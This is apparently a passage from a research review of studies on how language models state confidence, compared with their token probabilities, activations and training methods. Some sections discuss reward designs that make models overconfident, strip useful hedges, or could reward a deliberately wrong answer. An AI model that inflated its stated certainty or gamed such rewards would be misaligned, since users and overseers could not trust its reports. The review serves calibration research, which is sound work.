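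The two signals are loosely related. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 between them across individual answers. On the Google search questions, the correlation rose to between 0.75 and 0.95 when they sorted the answers by token confidence and averaged them within ten groups. Having only two words for stated confidence limits how high the correlations across individual answers can go, but a model that reported its token confidence would not have written "certain" after so many low-probability answers.

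### The same answer can have several token scores

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. When they read each answer's token probabilities, they changed only the text before the answer and kept the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed.

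| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| A request for a short answer only | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| A request for an answer and its probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, which was higher than token confidence in the first row and lower in the other two. Token confidence probably did worse in the first row because a chat model given only a question tends to reply with a full sentence. If the answer is "George Eliot" but the model would normally begin "The novel was written by", the name has a low probability as the start of the reply, however likely the model is to give that name later in the sentence.

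The third row is the prompt that produced the answers. Moving from the bare question to this prompt changed the difference in AUROC between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the original difference, 0.145. For ECE, the change was 0.287 and the original difference 0.304. On each metric, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear switches. The changes were at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

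Average ECE for token confidence was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) and after the full prompt (0.308). However, token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt.

Other scoring choices also change the difference in ECE between the two signals. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, mean token confidence after the full prompt fell from 0.73 to 0.27, and the difference in ECE changed by 0.224. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean over the whole answer changed it by about 0.06. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed it by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the full prompt.

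These problems are much smaller when the answer is a single letter. In a multiple-choice version, changing the prompt moved the AUROC difference by 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better, so the choice of prompt probably does not explain the medical results. Token confidence has generally ranked answers better than stated confidence when researchers measured it under the prompt that produced the answer. The choice of prompt for an audit depends on the audit's purpose.

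Kim and Kang also inserted answers for the models to rate. On average, a correct reference answer got only 5.6 points more stated confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. The models rejected absurd answers, giving those borrowed from unrelated questions an average of 18%. Wording had a large effect. On trivia, the standard form of a correct answer got 11 points more than the first alternative form on the dataset's list. Kim and Kang also cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) for the finding that chat models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own than when it appears to come from the user.

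### What hedging words track

A model might use a hedge such as "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by using each model's own behaviour to define the scale for its hedges. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

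For each sentence, the researchers sampled more replies to the same question and had another model judge which replies contradicted the sentence. The share of replies that did not contradict it is a form of sampling consistency. The value of a hedge is the average consistency of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with consistencies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7.

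Within a dataset, a hedge's value predicted the consistency of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the value came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so a reader who learned what a model's "probably" meant on trivia could not rely on that meaning on other datasets. Different hedges also had similar values. In 12 of the 13 models, a single hedge's value varied more between datasets than the values of different hedges varied within one dataset.

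Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order on every dataset, but much of that agreement came from including sentences with no hedge as a separate category. When Liu and Cohan removed this category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice of hedge. Larger models used hedges more consistently across datasets but did not separate the hedges more clearly.

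The study compared a model's hedges with the consistency of its answers, so a mistake that the model repeats every time counts as high confidence. It does not show how closely hedges follow token probabilities, and its main measures do not test whether a model hedges more when it is wrong.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model derives its stated confidence from its token probabilities, so they examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token.

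Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence in the answer. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so activations at the line break cannot reflect the request. If they determine the rating, the model must have computed its confidence before reading the request.

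The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The same change one token later had no effect. When they replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, the rating dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changes at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect the rating.

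Kumaran and colleagues used *attention blocking* to trace how this information reaches the rating. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens while processing a later one, and blocking switches it off between chosen positions. In a version with a short prompt and ratings from 0 to 9, they stopped the last position before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. Stopping that position from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

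Most ratings did not change in any of these tests, so the line break is probably not the only route for the information. Blocking access to the line break had no effect in the original, longer prompt. The researchers suggest that the information passed indirectly through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

They then used *linear probes* to test what information the activations contain. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to predict something such as the rating or whether the answer is right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes could predict confidence even at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the rating.

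*Variance partitioning* tests whether the activations add anything to the token probabilities. Researchers predict the rating from the log-probabilities alone, then from the log-probabilities and activations together, and compare the share of variance explained, $R^2$:

$$\text{unique contribution of activations} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

Six measures based on log-probabilities explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained 38%, including much that the log-probability measures did not, so the ratings reflect more than token probabilities.

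Despite the additional information, the ratings predicted correctness less well than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the information the activations add may be about the topic or phrasing, which could affect a rating without making it better at predicting correctness. Still, the main results held for other prompts and datasets and for Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of them held for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

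### What a cosine near zero means

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared the activations that predict accuracy with those that predict stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked for a confidence rating without a solution. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%.

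Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine between the probes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.04 in every layer. The probes therefore weight the activations in very different ways.

Accuracy and stated confidence can still be related when the cosine between the probe directions is zero. Suppose difficult questions lower two activations by the same amount, and the accuracy probe uses only one of them while the confidence probe uses only the other. The cosine is zero, yet the two predictions rise and fall together. In general, the covariance of the predictions is $a^\top \Sigma\, b$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Orthogonal probe directions guarantee zero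 covariance only in special cases, such as when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

A small cosine is also unsurprising in a space with this many dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is about 0.017 for the 3,584 activations per token in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The result shows that these two probes use different directions, but many different probes can predict equally well from the same activations.

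Miao and Ungar partly addressed this problem by finding ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left 96–99% of the confidence probe's explained variance, which is good evidence of a largely separate mechanism. Removing the confidence directions left 72–96% of the accuracy probe's explained variance. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, so they share some information.

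The relationship also depends on the method and the prompt. When the researchers defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases, the cosine reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 with one that asked for a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the second prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Asking for both tasks could be enough to cause the change.

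Their interventions give more direct evidence. Moving activations along the confidence direction changed the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 11% to 96%. In another test, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and adjusted the activations until the stated number was close to that target. This cut Mistral-7B's ECE on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033. The activations already contained the information needed for a much better-calibrated number, but the model's usual output did not reflect it.

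### Components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct factual questions and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high scores over low ones changed.

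The researchers focused on cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference, meaning that the model favoured its own mistake. They traced the preference in these cases to a small network of connections, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high scores. Many of the same components appeared on all three datasets, which suggests a general tendency to write high numbers. Because the researchers selected cases with this pattern, the result does not show how often a model favours its own mistakes.

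Replacing the activations of just ten components with fixed averages cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 on one set of factual questions. A milder adjustment left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161 for the full replacement. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so the full replacement probably removed some useful variation along with the inflation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components are only part of the system that produces stated confidence.

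### Do these findings conflict?

The studies seem to disagree about whether stated confidence reflects real self-evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues find that it draws on the model's assessment of its answer, while Miao and Ungar report that it fails to use the model's information about accuracy. Both findings can be true if a model evaluates its answer and a partly separate mechanism then turns that evaluation into a number.

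For example, suppose a model's internal evaluation $s$ is 0.9 for an easy question and 0.3 for a hard one, and the model computes its stated confidence as $0.92 + 0.04s$. The results are 0.956 and 0.932. If the model rounds to the nearest 5%, it states 95% both times, even though $s$ affected the calculation. A probe could still recover $s$, and an intervention that reduced the 0.92 would lower the stated confidence without changing $s$.

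This fits the clusters of high numbers in the medical study and the partial success of the interventions, but nobody has shown that real models use such a formula. The studies also examined different tasks. Gemma rated an answer already in its prompt, while the smaller models in Miao and Ungar's study mostly predicted whether they could solve a problem. Applying both sets of methods to the same model and prompt would show whether the line-break activations contain the accuracy information that stated confidence leaves out.

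### Why this does not settle what a successor inherits

None of these experiments trained a student on a teacher's output. In the closest test, Miao and Ungar used confidence directions from base models to change the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions. This worked in all three model families, so the directions partly survived post-training. But an instruction-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, whereas a student in text distillation may start with quite different ones.

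The student is also trained on the teacher's "90%" without the activations that produced it. It could learn to base the number on an evaluation of its own answers, or learn that "90%" usually follows an answer. If the teacher nearly always writes 90%, both fit the training text equally well. They would differ on questions that the student gets wrong and the teacher gets right, where only a student that evaluates its own answers would have a basis for writing a lower number.

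Partly separate mechanisms allow one signal to deteriorate while the other survives, but which one deteriorates depends on what training rewards. Testing this requires changing the training and measuring both signals before and after, using the same questions and prompts.

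## Training experiments: teaching a model to state its confidence

Researchers can train a model until the answers it marks "70%" are right about 70% of the time. The model may then be reporting an assessment of its own answers, or it may only have learned which numbers usually go with which kinds of question. Its stated confidence looks equally well calibrated in both cases. But if the model has only learned this association, an auditor can't infer anything about its token probabilities from its stated confidence, and the calibration may not hold on new questions.

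The idea goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which reports fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes that study's training targets as the model's average accuracy over groups of similar questions. If GPT-3 solved 60% of one type of problem, its target for every problem of that type would be 60%. A model can meet such a target by recognising the type of problem, without assessing its own answer. Newer methods set a target for each answer.

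### Turning repeated answers into words

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) build the confidence targets from how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions that the model has not trained on, then group the answers that mean the same thing. An answer's raw frequency is its group's share of the samples. Their main tests use multiple-choice questions, so grouping only requires extracting the chosen option and standardizing its format.

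These frequencies can be too high or too low, so the researchers correct them with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve to the observed results. If answers that appear in 90% of samples are right only 70% of the time, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.7. The researchers then divide the corrected probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", so 0.7 becomes "high confidence", and fine-tune the model on its own answers with these phrases attached.

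Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on both MMLU and questions about social situations when the researchers simply asked for it. Training raised this to 0.74 on MMLU and 0.78 on the social questions. Ministral-8B gained less, from 0.59 to 0.69 on MMLU and from 0.54 to 0.63 on the social questions.

Hager and colleagues also measured token confidence, as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64, lower than that of the trained phrases in all four comparisons. However, they reduced it to five levels to match the five phrases, which discards some of its ranking information. The models also wrote out their reasoning first, which can largely determine the final answer. In FLAN-T5, a smaller model whose earlier training included the calibration questions, token confidence did slightly better than the trained phrases (0.89 compared with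 0.87). All these token probabilities come from models without the confidence training, so the results don't show whether that training changes token probabilities.

The method can also teach a model to give wrong answers, because the model must train on examples of its own wrong answers to learn when to write "very low confidence". In another small model, Instruct-T5, allowing up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%.

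### Scoring the number directly

Li and colleagues avoid repeated sampling. Their method, ConfTuner, needs only one answer per question and a label saying whether it was right. They used the confidence numbers 0 to 100 for one model and 0 to 9 for two others, and read each number as a fraction $c_i$ of the maximum. If the model writes that number with probability $q_i$, training minimises the *tokenized Brier score*:

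$$\text{loss} = \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, always writing the same number $c_i$ gives an average loss of $(c_i - p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to $p$. With $p = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.21 for writing 70% and 0.27 for writing 95%.

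A model trained with ordinary log loss can write "certain" every time, even when it gives that word a probability of only 0.7. Training with the tokenized Brier score instead makes "70%" the most likely text in that case.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE averaged over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, with ECE falling from 0.378 to 0.287. Accuracy often dropped slightly, for example from 36.2% to 33.2% for Llama on HotpotQA.

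The study compared the trained model's stated confidence with the original Llama's probability that its answer was "True", the measure Kadavath and colleagues introduced, but not with the probability of the answer's tokens. The "True" probability had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as the trained model's stated confidence, but a much worse ECE of 0.343. The original model could therefore already rank its answers about as well, and training mostly taught it to express that information in text and on the right scale.

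For models that reason before answering, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the reward in reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee that the likeliest answer earns the most. An answer with an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

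### When the number fails but the probabilities still work

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages so that the evidence was often incomplete. The table also gives averages across six datasets that they did not train on.

| Signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
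|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token confidence, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same after ordinary reinforcement learning (63.0%) and RLCR (62.1%). The Brier reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

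After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores a model with 63% accuracy would get by writing 100% after every answer. Training did not require a confidence number, so the number probably lost its remaining variation as a side effect. Yet the same model's token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the RLCR model. Uninformative stated confidence is therefore not evidence that token confidence is also uninformative.

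This did not happen when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. The ordinary model's token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.52, and its stated confidence had one of 0.47. They attribute the poor calibration of token confidence to the model settling on an answer during its reasoning, which makes the final tokens nearly certain. A second model that they trained to spot the first one's mathematical mistakes reached 0.78, so the mistakes were predictable, though not from either confidence measure.

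How much stated confidence degrades also varies between models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. On mathematics, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence barely changed, going from 0.719 to 0.732. On general reasoning, it fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.642, and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515.

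### A planned failure and an unplanned rescue

The choice of training examples can decide whether a model learns to vary its confidence at all. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a protocol for Gemma 3 4B, with stopping rules, before running the evaluation. On 1,000 trivia questions, the original model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token probabilities and 0.837 for the best linear probe on its activations. The model therefore had information about whether its answers were correct that its stated confidence did not reflect.

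Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions. The confidence target depended on how many of the ten were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. A control model was trained on the same answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled between questions.

The planned protocol failed, and the rules called for the study to stop. Cacioli then removed the filter, trained on all 2,000 questions and repeated the evaluation.

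| Trivia results | Original model | Planned protocol, with filter | Unplanned version, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The filter left 1,107 questions, of which 963 had a target of 95%, so a model could fit most of them by writing 95% every time. The 893 excluded questions supplied nearly all the low targets. Without the filter, the model had to tell the two groups apart to fit its training data. Learning the format of a confidence statement was not enough, since the control with shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance.

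Even after the rescue, the model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated. It wrote either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%, so the low figure was about 17 points too low and the high figure about 18 points too high. The paper's direct comparison on matched questions also shows an AUROC gain of 0.168, smaller than the 0.220 difference between the two headline scores.

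Cacioli presents the rescue as exploratory, because it came from one model, one training run and a change made after seeing the first result. The result does not show that the model's underlying ability to assess itself improved. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence, and the new answers may have been easier to sort into right and wrong. The wrong answers in the training text probably did not cause the fall, since accuracy dropped just as far when they were filtered out. The model always or never got the answer right on 84.6% of the training questions, so it may also have learned surface features of those questions.

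The comparison with repeated sampling also needs care, because the ten-sample signal is the number of correct answers among the ten, and counting them requires an answer key. Cacioli reports that this signal had an AUROC of 0.999 and that the trained number recovers about three-quarters of it. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, ordinary sampling consistency would be 100%, but Cacioli's target would be 5%.

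On 498 MMLU questions not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. The control's accuracy was 56.1%, but software could read only 66 of its replies, compared with 470 from the rescued model. These differences in format make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the confidence targets.

A developer who keeps only a teacher's correct answers for distillation could remove the low-confidence examples in the same way. Wang and colleagues keep these examples in their fine-tuning stage, *CalibSFT*, where the model learns reasoning and answers only from its correct responses but learns confidence from all its responses. Each confidence target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response, so if the model solves a question 40% of the time, a correct response gets 70% and an incorrect one gets 20%. Restricting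 the confidence training to correct responses raised ECE on mathematics from 0.142 to 0.170. This was much milder than the failure in Gemma, probably because the targets for correct responses still varied between 50% and 100%.

### Numbers that a model rarely writes

A narrow range of confidence also makes later correction harder. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the numbers it actually writes. Wang and colleagues show this for a model that writes the confidence number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. If that number earns an average reward of $u_i$ and the average over all numbers is $J$, the update to its score $s_i$ is proportional to

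$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some questions, and states its confidence as either 60% or 95%. If it states each half the time, training with a Brier reward raises the model's score for 60% at a rate of about 0.03. If it states 60% only once in a thousand replies, the rate is about 0.0001, although 60% is still the more accurate confidence.

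Wang and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-8B and two other models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model was mostly shifting between a few habitual numbers. On separate mathematics benchmarks, however, the finished model had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original. Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.863 and cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086.

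CalibSFT on its own improved calibration more reliably than discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. On general reasoning, which was not part of the training, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but discrimination (AUROC) worsened from 0.657 to 0.612.

### What a model learns to predict

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model bases its confidence on after training. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then read the predictions from a linear probe rather than from written words, so the experiment tests what a model can learn about its own accuracy separately from how it would phrase its confidence.

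For each question, the researchers defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They compared this with how concentrated its probabilities were:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. The concentration is 0 if the probabilities are all equal and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its concentration is 0.88. If the first option is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01.

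Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73, though some of the increase may come from using a probe instead of written numbers. On held-out science and medical topics, the learned confidence correlated more strongly with concentration than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27.

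In models trained on arithmetic, stated confidence also switched to tracking concentration when the questions were about science or medicine. For individual questions, confidence was closer to accuracy when the question resembled the training data and closer to concentration when it did not. The models learned to match their confidence to concentration early in training and to accuracy only later.

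Qwen3.5-9B often stated high confidence on the medical questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. It had no general way to detect errors that it made with certainty. A model can learn that it tends to fail on topics close to its training data, but that knowledge does not carry over to other topics. An audit that uses questions similar to those in the confidence training could therefore greatly overstate how well the model detects its mistakes on other topics.

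### Do the two signals move together?

Yax and colleagues provide the best evidence of a link between stated confidence and answer probabilities, since the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions followed its own answer probabilities. If those probabilities stopped matching accuracy, confidence that followed them would too. However, the link does not show that training one signal improves the other. The weights added to predict confidence left the model unable to answer questions, so the researchers took the answer probabilities from the original model.

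Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT improved the written number and two other measures, "token probability" and "self-consistency", but both of these also depend on how the model states its confidence. For token probability, they take the model's probabilities for the ten possible digits after "0." and compute a weighted average of the corresponding values. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. Their self-consistency score averages the stated numbers from all samples that gave the most common answer.

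Both measures are therefore other ways of reading stated confidence. With CalibSFT, AUROC on mathematics was 0.863 for the written number and 0.877 for the digit probabilities, so the digit probabilities contain slightly more information than the written number. The result does not show whether the probability of the answer itself became more informative.

Other experiments suggest that a model can state useful confidence without using its own answer probabilities. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o, whose token probabilities Llama cannot access. Its ratings had a higher average AUROC than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.628 versus 0.595) and a lower ECE. When Llama gave its confidence before answering a question itself, its AUROC was 0.643, not far below the 0.674 it reached when it answered first. Llama could therefore use much of what it had learned with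 only the question.

Still, the training carried over to uncertainty expressed in words. Li and colleagues trained Llama only on percentages, then asked it to express its uncertainty in ordinary prose. GPT-4o estimated how confident each reply sounded, and these estimates had an AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the original model.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal workings before and after training. The reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Next-token probabilities changed most at the confidence digits, and the activations remained similar overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened information the model already had.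 This fits Miao and Ungar's finding that activations can contain information about accuracy that the stated number does not reflect. The result also suggests that stated confidence can become much better calibrated while the probabilities of the answer change little.

The evidence that the signals can separate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve together.

### Why training may remove hedges

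Ordinary post-training does not preserve useful expressions of doubt, which is part of why developers need to teach them again. Human preferences may be one cause of the loss. Hager and colleagues cite *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, as finding that annotators tend to prefer text with fewer markers of uncertainty. They suggest that this preference may explain why models overstate their confidence, but they do not test that explanation.

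A language model can pick up such preferences from a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the language model's replies during training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), by Leng and colleagues, includes stated confidence scores in the reward model's training. Damani and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can become overconfident after reinforcement learning even if they were well calibrated before.

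Suppose a reward model or an AI judge gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, but subtracts 0.1 for any hedge. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 on average without a hedge and 0.8 with one. An answer with a 30% chance scores 0.3 without a hedge and 0.2 with one. Any answer scores 0.1 higher without a hedge, however likely it is to be right, so training removes useful hedges along with needless ones.

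Overconfidence can arise without a judge that has this bias. Damani and colleagues trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using an automatic check of correctness, and its stated confidence still ended up looking like a constant 100%. The experiment measured numerical confidence rather than hedging words, so it cannot show how much of any loss of hedging comes from people's preferences.

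Training preserves useful hedges only if the reward depends on both the hedge and whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues tested such a reward by training a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the probability of a right answer is $p$, the average reward is $7p - 2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so using the marker earns more when $p$ is below about 0.57. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%.

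## Copying experiments: what happens to token probabilities

Unlike the models in the experiments above, many successor models get no explicit confidence targets. They train on answers that they or an earlier model wrote, and their token probabilities change as a side effect. In studies that measured both the overall level of confidence and the ranking of answers, the level usually changed more, and whether it rose or fell depended on details of the training procedure.

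### Five rounds of self-training

In the most detailed test, Sumit and colleagues started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and a fixed set of 3,000 trivia and search questions. In each round, the model answered every question once with a top-p setting of 0.95, then trained on its own answers for two passes. The result became the model for the next round. They ran five rounds with each of three random seeds, and never told the model which answers were right.

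To track confidence, they gave every version the same 600 multiple-choice questions, none of them from the training set, and recorded the probabilities of the option letters. They kept these probabilities at full precision because the original model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the questions. Rounding would have created many ties, and any training that only made the probabilities less extreme would then have seemed to improve the ranking by breaking those ties.

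The original model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%. Almost any change that lowers the confidence of such an overconfident model improves its ECE, so the researchers calibrated the original model first. They fitted a temperature (about 10.5 on average) on half of the questions, then applied it to the final model's answers on the other half. Mean confidence minus accuracy measures the final model's drift from this calibrated start, and positive values mean overconfidence.

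| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Drift from a calibrated start | about 0 | +0.049 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but confidence ended about five points too high. This drift would have been easy to miss without the initial calibration, because raw ECE rose by only 0.015. An average confidence of 96.3% has little room to rise.

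The ranking did get worse among the most confident answers. Of the 120 answers with the highest confidence, about 104 were right at the start and 96 after five rounds. Average precision, which gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell in all three seeds. AUROC weighs every pair of answers equally, so it can miss a decline among the most confident answers, which a reader is least likely to check.

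Refitting the temperature on labelled answers barely changed the final model's calibration. Its ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with the new one, compared with 0.074 for the calibrated original model. Differences this small could be noise, but there is no sign that rescaling alone restores the original calibration.

### Why the model sharpened

The standard loop does not meet the conditions of the zero-gradient argument, because it truncates the model's samples and trains on each one twice. Sumit and colleagues removed the truncation and the repeated training, separately and together, and tracked the entropy of the answers the model wrote for training. In the standard loop, this entropy fell by 60% over four rounds.

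| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Drift in multiple-choice confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 80% | +0.049 |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one seed) | 86% | +0.026 |
| Two passes over half of the answers | 88% | −0.003 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94% | −0.017 |
| One pass, exact sampling (one seed) | 100% | −0.073 |

Dropping the second pass had the largest effect. A single pass also means less training, so the researchers trained a control model on half of the answers twice, for the same number of steps as the single-pass model. The control lost entropy about twice as fast, so repetition is itself harmful.

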